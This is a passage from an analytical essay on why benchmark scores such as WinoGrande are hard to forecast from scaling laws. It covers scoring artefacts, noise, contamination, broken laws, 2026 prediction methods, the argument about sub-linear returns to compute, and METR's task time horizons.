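Multiple-choice tests cause particular trouble because the score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation step by step for five model families and a dozen benchmarks, including WinoGrande:

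1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed choices, which gives the right answer's share.
4. Score 1 if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The first quantity is the negative of a loss, and it improves steadily with compute. The third and fourth also depend on the wrong answer choices, which a scaling law for loss doesn't cover.

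WinoGrande has only two choices, so the effect is easy to see. In the question about Johnny's keto diet, the test compares the probability of "are saccharine" after "fruits" and after "vegetables". As models improve, they may find these words likelier in both sentences. Here are made-up figures for three models:

| Model | Probability after "fruits" (right) | Probability after "vegetables" (wrong) | Loss on the right answer | Share of the right answer | Score |
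|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.010 | 0.008 | 4.61 | 56% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.020 | 0.025 | 3.91 | 44% | 0 |
| Large | 0.040 | 0.020 | 3.22 | 67% | 1 |

The loss on the right answer falls steadily, by 0.69 at each step. But the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, because the probability of the wrong answer first triples and then drops. A forecaster therefore could not work out the last column from the fourth alone.

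Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely each question's result tracked training compute within a model family. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the right answer. Only 40% did when it was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed choices, and converting that share to a score of 0 or 1 lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks, including WinoGrande, had similar patterns.

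The Brier score, which is smoother than accuracy, did not solve the problem. It adds up the squared differences between each choice's share and its ideal value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so lower is better. The three models in the example get 0.40, 0.62 and 0.22, and the medium model still looks worse than the small one. The Brier score keeps more information about the share than accuracy does, but it can't undo the division in step 3.

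When a question has four choices, whether the model picks the right answer depends on how the wrong answers split the remaining share. A right answer with a 40% share is picked if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 60%. WinoGrande avoids this difficulty because it has only two choices, so the model picks the right answer whenever its share exceeds half. The loose link between loss and accuracy on WinoGrande therefore comes mainly from step 3.

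These correlations describe single questions, whereas forecasters need only the average over 1,267 of them. A question scored 0 or 1 can hardly track compute closely, even if the average does. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that shifts in probability between wrong answers don't cancel out in an average, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. They are right, but Krajewski's direct formula does not use wrong answers and still predicted WinoGrande accuracy to within 1.2 points, so the average can be quite regular over short extrapolations. Schaeffer's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why Bhagia's link from loss to WinoGrande accuracy was so inaccurate even when given the true loss on right answers.

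Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. They found that these probabilities tend to rise together with compute, which is encouraging. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of a wrong one varied by several orders of magnitude, and they did not try to extrapolate it.

### Too few questions and wrong labels

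Even a perfectly regular trend would look uneven on a short test. If a model can answer a share *p* of all questions of a certain kind, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 75% accuracy, the standard error from having a limited number of questions is 1.2 percentage points on WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions and 1.0 on its 1,767 test questions. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, such as HellaSwag, it is 0.4.

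A standard error of 1.2 points in each score can substantially change a fitted slope. Suppose accuracy really rises by 8.4 points per order of magnitude of compute, and a forecaster estimates the slope from two models that are one order of magnitude apart. If the errors of the two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.7 points, so slopes of 6.7 and 10.1 would both be unsurprising. Ten more points would appear to require 31 times the compute with the first slope and 10 times with the second, while the true figure is 15.5. Using more models narrows this range. It is also narrower because all models answer the same questions, so some of their errors cancel. The best prompted scores, from 87.5% to 89.5%, are also too close together to rank with confidence.

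Wrong labels cause a different kind of error, which more models can't reduce. Suppose 5% of the questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that finds the true answer to a share *q* of all questions will then score

0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.90*q*

If 5% of the labels on a two-choice benchmark were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, and every ten points of real improvement would add only nine points to the score. This is because measured accuracy on the mislabelled questions falls from 50% to zero as the model improves from guessing to answering perfectly. Ambiguous questions have much the same effect. If 10% of the labels were random instead, the expected scores would be the same.

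The share of bad WinoGrande labels is hard to infer from the published scores. The human majority vote disagreed with 6% of the labels and the best fine-tuned model with about 4%, but neither figure measures bad labels alone. Even a difference of a point or two matters because the compute forecasts are so sensitive to the assumed ceiling.

An average can also combine groups of questions that improve at different rates. *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws* (Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ten imaginary systems and 1,000 imaginary questions. Scores rise quickly and then level off on one group of questions, and rise slowly on the other. The average scores of the first seven systems form a nearly straight line, but extending it overestimates the scores of the last three. A small neural network that is given each question's group predicts those three scores correctly.

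This is an artificial example in which the groups are known and clearly separated. Groups in real benchmarks are less distinct, and Schellaert and colleagues list features that may distinguish them, including mislabelling, disagreement over labels and ambiguity. WinoGrande has at least one obvious division, since about half its pairs were meant to describe people and the rest objects. If models learn to answer the questions about objects first, the overall curve will flatten once they have learned them, even if they keep improving steadily on the questions about people.

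### Leaked test questions

Language models learn from web text, which may include the test questions and their answers. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would otherwise get a share *q* right, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*. A model that would otherwise score 80% gets 82% if it has memorised a tenth of the test. Large models generally memorise more than small ones, so leaked questions can make the curve steeper as well as higher.

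WinoGrande is exposed to contamination because researchers mostly report scores on the validation questions, whose answers are public. Contamination would not explain GPT-4's shortfall, since it would have raised the score. It is also hard to prove. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one of their five model families, INCITE, departed slightly from the pattern of the others, and they could only speculate that its training data contained benchmark questions.

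Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran a more systematic check on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Models released before the competition could not have seen its problems. The researchers predicted AIME scores from scores on an older test, MATH-500, and asked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Among 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). A similar check on WinoGrande would need models from before its release in 2019, which were too weak to be of much use.

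### Sudden jumps

On some benchmarks, small models score near zero and larger ones suddenly do well. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and they are the hardest to forecast because the small models' scores show no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent example from the Delphi models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP solves between 0.5% and 2% of the problems, while the model trained with 10²³ FLOP solves 25.9%.

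Some jumps come from how researchers score the test. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If a series of models gets each token right with a probability of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.97, and mistakes are independent, the models produce the whole answer 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 74% of the time. Accuracy per token improves gradually, but the score seems to jump between the second model and the third. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model that can solve one problem in a thousand will score exactly zero on a 200-question test about 82% of the time, the same score as a model that can't solve any.

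Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains many of the sudden jumps in earlier work, but their results with the Brier score suggest that a smoother metric doesn't always make a benchmark predictable. Lourie and colleagues also cite research in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent" after a change of metric.

WinoGrande is less prone to sudden jumps in score because each question requires a single choice, not a series of steps that must all succeed. GPT-3's scores on it rise gradually with scale once they exceed 50%, the level expected from guessing.

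### Curves with a bend

If accuracy improves at one rate for small models and another for large ones, a single simple curve will fail somewhere. Ethan Caballero and colleagues therefore proposed a formula that can change direction, which they call a broken neural scaling law. With one break, it is

error = *a* + *b* × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−c₁*f*)

C is compute and *d* is where the break occurs. Well below *d*, the last factor is close to 1 and the error above *a* follows a power law with exponent c₀. Well above *d*, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. *f* determines how gradual the change is. On log-log axes, the curve above *a* looks like two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. Each further break adds three coefficients.

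In response to Finnveden's 2023 update, Caballero objected that S-shaped curves extrapolate neural network performance poorly and said forecasters should use the broken law instead. Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy to extend a line from the last few points. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a power law only to scores above about 50% on his normalised scale. This assumes that how fast models improve on random guessing reveals little about how fast they approach the maximum score, an assumption he found plausible.

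On WinoGrande, a normalised 50% is a raw score of about 75%, and only the largest GPT-3 model scores above that in the few-shot tests. The compromise is therefore roughly the power law through GPT-3 and GPT-4, the most pessimistic of the three simple curves. That curve is fitted to two points, so Finnveden's worry about noise also applies to his own suggestion.

Caballero is right that benchmark scores need not follow a logistic curve, but the extra flexibility of a broken law can make predictions less accurate. In Krajewski's WinoGrande test, a six-coefficient broken law did worse than the simpler formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also compared logistic and broken laws, giving both the true loss of the models whose scores were to be predicted. The broken law was more accurate on only four of ten benchmarks. On WinoGrande, its average error was 1.85 points,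 compared with 1.66 for the logistic law.

The greater difficulty is that the data contain no sign of a break that occurs beyond the largest model in the fit. The formula can describe such a break afterwards, but it can't predict it.

### The predictors of 2026

Four newer methods try to avoid these problems by using more information than a model's average loss and final score. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to continue accuracy curves instead of choosing a formula. Its inputs are a model's scores from early in training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text. The token probabilities add information because two models with the same average loss can give very different probabilities to particular tokens. The network was trained on 144 training runs in DataDecide, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 66 tasks for each.

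In the tests, the network was given the first 20% of a training run and predicted accuracy over the rest, so it extrapolated to at most five times the compute. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, even though the logistic laws were given the true future loss. The test runs included models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with an architecture new to the network. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of the results, so its uncertainty estimates were about right. Roughly 90% of the improvement came from using past accuracy and a flexible model, and only 10% from the token probabilities.

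On WinoGrande, the network's predictions were off by 1.46 points, only 0.2 less than the logistic law's. Little improvement was possible, because sampling error alone would produce an average miss of about 1.1 points on 1,267 questions at scores not far above chance. The method also needs data from the start of the training run it predicts, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but can't estimate the compute needed for a model whose training hasn't begun.

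*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) replaces average loss with measures of how well a model follows an expert's written solution. Examples include how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions, and how uncertain the model is at that point. Ten such measures and eight ways of weighting the tokens give 80 proxy metrics. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give the right next step a high probability, so these metrics can improve before the benchmark score does.

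Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and predicted its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. Over ten benchmarks, the curve based on their proxy had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. On WinoGrande, the errors were 1.0 points for the proxy, 7.8 for loss and 1.8 for compute. Each of these figures comes from a single forecast for a single model, so luck plays a large part. The curve based on compute predicted OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to within 0.05 points but was off by 12.9 points on CommonsenseQA. The proxy was the best of the three on only five of the ten benchmarks, though it avoided very large errors. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the curves hold from one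 model size to another, which an estimate of required compute depends on.

Zhang and colleagues instead ask how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results for thousands of models after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable product. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that about 98% of the models should score below. This avoids treating a badly trained model as evidence of what the compute allows.

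The main test was whether a curve fitted to models from one period still held for models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The researchers estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on these problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. A more flexible curve predicted the next period slightly less well than the S-shaped one. The researchers deliberately compared only models within the same range of compute, so the main test involved no extrapolation to larger budgets. WinoGrande was not among the six benchmarks.

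The longest extrapolation comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who tackled benchmarks on which small models score close to zero. They make the questions easier by giving hints and vary the amount of help. One method reveals the first part of a worked solution, another shows the solution with some of the words hidden, and a third lets a stronger model, which has seen the solution, influence the choice of each token. Small models then score above zero, and their accuracy rises smoothly with both compute and help. The researchers fit one formula to all these results:

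accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A and L are the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor that allows for models scoring near zero. Setting H to zero and entering the larger model's compute gives the forecast for the real benchmark. The approach works because more help affects accuracy much as more compute does, so small models' results with hints can stand in for larger models' results.

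The method that mixes in a stronger model, fitted to Delphi models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted GSM8K accuracy at 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Across several model families, on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%.

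When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one training run at each Delphi budget instead of averaging several with different random seeds, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Beyond about ten times the compute, the two methods that need no stronger model had large errors in opposite directions, and only their average predicted well. Predictions at 10²³ FLOP can be checked against only one Delphi model.

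A forecast of 94% on WinoGrande would have to extrapolate to roughly 17 to 220 times the compute of Nemotron, the largest model with both a score and published training figures. The hinted forecast extrapolated over a greater ratio, but its target used only about a third of GPT-3's compute, and the difficulty was at the bottom of the curve. WinoGrande's difficulty is at the top, where hints may help little. A hint towards the answer marked correct will raise the score even when that answer is wrong, so hinted scores could hide the ceiling the forecaster needs to find.

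## The argument that returns to scale are sub-linear

Forecasts of the compute needed for 94% on WinoGrande differ by more than a factor of ten, but on every curve each further gain takes a multiple of the compute already used. Critics of scaling argue that if each step takes several times as much compute as the last, developers will run out of money, chips or electricity before their models understand language as well as people do.

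### What the argument assumes

Returns to scale describe how output responds when the input is multiplied. If f(C) is the output from an amount of compute C, returns are sub-linear when

f(kC) < k × f(C)

for every *k* above 1.

Returns can be sub-linear to very different degrees. If output grows as the square root of compute, doubling it takes four times the compute. If output grows as C^0.05, where C is compute, doubling it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. If output grows with the logarithm of compute, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of output.

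People often call all of these "diminishing returns", but the term covers two different cases. With a logarithm, each extra FLOP adds less than the one before, but the total has no upper limit. If instead every tenfold increase in compute adds half as much as the previous one, the total approaches a limit that no amount of compute can exceed. Only a target above such a limit is impossible in principle; with a logarithm or a small power, reaching the target just takes a lot of compute.

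The argument therefore needs more than sub-linear returns. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. A model's abilities grow with the logarithm of training compute, or with a small power of it.
2. The cost of training grows roughly in proportion to compute.
3. Measured on the same scale, current models are still far from human-level understanding.
4. Developers cannot keep multiplying their spending.

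It follows that scaling current methods will stall before models reach human-level understanding. This conclusion depends on whether closing the remaining gap takes more orders of magnitude of compute than developers can afford. A nearby target can be affordable even when returns are very poor.

### Error rates, coding tests and loss

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) argued that returns to scale are sub-linear before GPT-4 or Chinchilla existed. It first derived a theoretical minimum for the compute needed. Deep networks work well when they have more parameters than data points, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Compute depends on the product of the two, so it grows at least as the square of the amount of data. Statistical theory also implies that halving a model's error takes at least four times the data, and therefore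 at least 4², or 16, times the compute.

They then examined 1,058 research papers to see what had happened in practice. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, compute had grown as about the ninth power of performance, measured as the reciprocal of the error rate. At that rate, halving the error takes 2⁹, or 512, times the compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could take from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute.

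Thompson and colleagues extended the trends to lower error rates and estimated the cost on the hardware of the time. They used both a power law and an exponential curve, since the two fitted the data about equally well:

| ImageNet error rate | Cost with a power law | Cost with an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (2020 level) | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | $100 billion | $10¹⁹ |
| 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |

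They did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They concluded that developers would have to find far more efficient methods or see progress stall.

The figures are too uncertain to use as price estimates. At an error rate of 5%, the two curves differ by a factor of 100 million. The power-law column implies that reaching 5% takes 100,000 times the compute, whereas the ninth power gives only about 1,800 times. The column seems to use a second estimate, based on the number of processors, their speed and how long they ran, which gave an exponent of about 14. The choice between these two ways of measuring compute changes the estimate by a factor of about 60. The data show that lower error has required much more compute, but they are little help in predicting how much the next improvement would cost.

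In *Scaling AI* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn applied the same reasoning to a programming test. OpenAI had published a curve relating compute to the share of attempts that solved the problems. Lohn converted the compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million. On this curve, a $10 million model succeeds about 64% of the time and a $100 million model 74%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model about 91%.

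The record at the time was already 94.4%, set by a system that adapted GPT-4 for programming. Lohn estimated that reaching that score by scaling alone would have cost over a quadrillion dollars. He concluded that inventive use of existing models could achieve more than huge investments in larger ones.

The comparison is slightly unfair because OpenAI's curve covers only 23 problems of one difficulty level, while the record is for the whole test. But GPT-4 scored 67% on the whole test, 7 points below its place on the curve, so easier questions probably don't explain the record. A better explanation is that the curve describes one way of using a model. The curve limits only what scaling alone can do, and the sub-linear argument is also only about scaling.

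Lohn also gives evidence for the premises about cost and spending. A compute-optimal model that costs 100 times as much to train also costs about ten times as much to run. The wait between successive GPT models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and growth in the compute of the largest training runs seemed to be slowing. But that compute kept growing. Thompson and colleagues cite roughly tenfold annual growth from 2012 to 2019, and by January 2025 Epoch AI's estimate was still fourfold annual growth.

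The philosopher Toby Ord gave the argument its most general form in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought. Ord points out that the best-known graph in Kaplan's paper looks like steady progress only because both axes are logarithmic. On that graph, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow so steeply.

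Ord found the same pattern in the improvements users notice. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times its predecessor's compute. OpenAI's graphs for its o1 model show accuracy on a mathematics competition rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, much as GPT-3's few-shot scores on WinoGrande do. Better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but in Ord's view they lowered the whole curve of compute against performance without making it less steep.

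Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* replies that returns to scale have always diminished, and that "diminishing returns" should instead mean results worse than the known power laws predict. This is a useful standard for judging news reports that scaling has "hit a wall", because a model that costs ten times as much and is only slightly better may be performing exactly as those laws predict.

It does not answer Ord's or Thompson's argument, though, because that argument assumes that the curve continues. An accurate scaling law can predict that the next improvement will be unaffordable. Gwern's standard is also hard to apply to the largest models, whose developers rarely publish both loss and compute. According to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on AI, OpenAI published in November 2026 how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time. Readers can use such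 a record to detect a departure from the power law only if they also know how much compute each model took.

### Changing the measure of output

Ord's factor of a million depends on measuring progress by the whole loss. But part of that loss is irreducible, and failing to predict a stranger's phone number, for example, doesn't show a lack of understanding.

Counting only reducible loss changes the result greatly. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute under Hoffmann's published formula, and about 50 times under the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which gives an exponent of 0.178.

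Ord thinks Hoffmann's results show even worse returns to scale than Kaplan's, because their loss curve flattens on log-log axes, so the compute needed to reduce loss grows faster than a power law. He is right about total loss. On Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute will halve the loss of a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, because half that loss is below the irreducible loss. But even a perfect predictor could not get below the irreducible loss, so the flattening is not evidence that models are running out of things to learn.

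The same calculation works for other measures:

| Measure | Improvement | Compute multiplied by | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Halved | about 1 million | Kaplan's compute law |
| ImageNet error rate | Halved | about 500 | Thompson's ninth power |
| WinoGrande error rate | Halved | about 145 | GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| Reducible loss | Halved | about 90 | Hoffmann's published fit |
| Reducible loss | Halved | about 50 | The corrected fit |
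| WinoGrande odds, after normalising | Doubled | about 26 | GPT-3 and GPT-4 |

The two WinoGrande figures probably understate the compute that scaling alone would require, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in more than compute. They are still useful for comparing measures, since the same pair of scores gives a factor of 145 for errors and 26 for odds.

Every factor in the table is far above two, so returns are sub-linear by all these measures, and the premise about gains is correct. But the factors range from 26 to a million, and the argument includes no reason to think that total loss is the measure closest to understanding. Reducible loss is a better candidate, because its reciprocal is proportional to how much text an ideal judge needs to tell the model from a person, though this measures imitation, which is not quite the same as understanding.

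Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of returns because it has a maximum. GPT-3's normalised few-shot score on WinoGrande is 55%, so a perfect system would score only 1.8 times as high. Increasing compute by more than a factor of 1.8 must therefore give sub-linear returns in accuracy, no matter what the system learns.

The returns in Lohn's forecast look better when measured by failure rate than by success rate. Between the $100 million model and the trillion-dollar one, the success rate rises from 74% to 91%, which looks like a poor return on 10,000 times the money, while the failure rate falls by almost two-thirds, from 26% to 9%. The drop in failures is more relevant to someone who has to check and repair every failed program. The improvement is still expensive, since at that pace halving the failures takes about 400 times the money.

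### Small gains over many steps

Failure rates matter most in long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is for this reason. Suppose a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. It completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. The longest task that it finishes with probability *s* then has a length of

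H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a 50% chance of success, the lengths are:

| Accuracy per step | Steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a short test but allows tasks ten times as long. Similarly, a model that gets 87.5% of WinoGrande questions right has an even chance of answering about five in a row correctly, while one that gets 94% right has an even chance of answering about 11 in a row.

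This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a flattening benchmark that further gains are worthless, but it weakens the argument for sub-linear returns less than the paper's title suggests. When errors are rare, the length of task a model can complete is close to 0.69 divided by its error rate, so halving the error rate doubles that length. If halving the error rate takes 145 times the compute, as the WinoGrande scores imply, so does doubling the task length. Task length has no upper limit, but compounding leaves the exponent on compute unchanged, so returns remain sub-linear unless doubling compute at least halves the error rate.

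Removing the ceiling is still important. Developers have been increasing compute exponentially, which produces only linear progress over time if ability grows with the logarithm of compute. If task length instead grows as a power of compute, even a small one, it grows exponentially over time, though this growth can be slow. With compute rising fourfold each year and the WinoGrande exponent of 0.14, tasks would become only about 21% longer per year.

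Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so almost all mistakes would be in execution.

The assumption failed because accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. All but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were nearly perfect on the first step. At a constant 99% accuracy, they would have had a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

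To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces it. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

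Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of their earlier answers was correct, but errors in that record still lowered their accuracy. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

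Nevertheless, bigger models within each family lasted for many more turns, although most models were equally good at the first step. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were diminishing, but they sensibly did not fit a scaling law, since they had at most four sizes per family.

They also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even the largest models failed beyond about six steps without written reasoning. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, which are too close for an ordinary benchmark to distinguish. The models are now old, but the example shows how short tests can hide a fivefold difference in the length of task a model can complete.

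Adding numbers is much simpler than real work. Real tasks can have several correct plans, and a worker can often notice and undo a mistake, which the formula does not account for. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Time horizons and the growth of compute

The best-known measurements of longer tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a human takes. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take humans two hours, which the model usually finishes much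 faster.

Horizons have grown exponentially. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at less than four minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

These rates can be compared with the growth of training compute. If the horizon grows as C^x, then *x* is the doubling time of compute divided by the doubling time of the horizon. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year, so it doubles every 183 days. Effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, grows about 12-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, so it doubles every 102 days.

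| Period | Horizon doubles every | Apparent exponent, training compute | Apparent exponent, effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The exponents above 1 for training compute since 2023 do not refute the premise about gains, although they would mean super-linear returns if only compute had changed. METR orders models by release date, and between releases developers also improved training data, expanded reinforcement learning, gave models better tools and let them reason for longer before answering. The table attributes all the resulting progress to compute. Even the column for effective compute relies on one average rate of algorithmic improvement, which may not apply to long software tasks.

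A later METR investigation shows how large an effect the other factors can have. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR reported in November 2026 that scores on a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

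The recent pace may also be partly temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending. Developers can quickly multiply a small reinforcement learning budget, but they cannot keep doing so once it is a large part of the total.

The horizons themselves are also imprecise. When METR replaced and added tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times; the rest had estimates. METR later also corrected a statistical mistake. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns in *Task-Completion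 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for them than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the start of this flat range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was beyond its end, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 probably comes from models crossing it.

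The flat stretch is hard to reconcile with simple compounding of errors, which would make every longer task harder. METR's results for GPT-5 also fit that explanation poorly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random slips, most tasks would have mixed results. A task's requirements seem to matter at least as much as its length, so the formula from Sinha and colleagues can't be the whole explanation for METR's trend.

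Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a program scores every task, that few tasks punish mistakes, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, that companies' own data show much shorter horizons, and slower growth at 80% reliability, than extrapolations of METR's graph.

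OpenAI's figures support the first part of that complaint. *Research acceleration* estimates that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, which implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. But the horizon is still growing fast. In March the agents had succeeded on 23% of tasks of that length, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

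METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress continued on tasks with answers that a program can check, but that models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Fast growth in time horizons on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about the returns to scale in understanding more generally.

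### How poor returns coexisted with fast progress

Ord accepts that progress has been fast, and explains it by saying that compute had a lot of room to grow. Early training runs were so cheap that developers could increase their budgets thousands of times over and still afford them. The leaders of AI companies judged this worthwhile because the possible reward was enormous, perhaps a system that could replace more than half of human labour. Spending rose so quickly that yearly progress was impressive, even though progress per dollar was probably getting worse by most measures.

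He adds that income may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. A slightly more reliable program can be worth far more if it no longer needs constant supervision. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, developers can keep building larger models until they run short of power, chips or data. Before then, they may build systems that can improve AI methods.

This resolves the paradox about the past, but leaves open how far the remaining room extends. The answer depends on the target. The next table applies Finnveden's 2020 price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to compute estimates from earlier forecasts, and shows how long it would take to reach them from GPT-4's compute if training runs kept growing fourfold each year:

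| Target | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Years of growth after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
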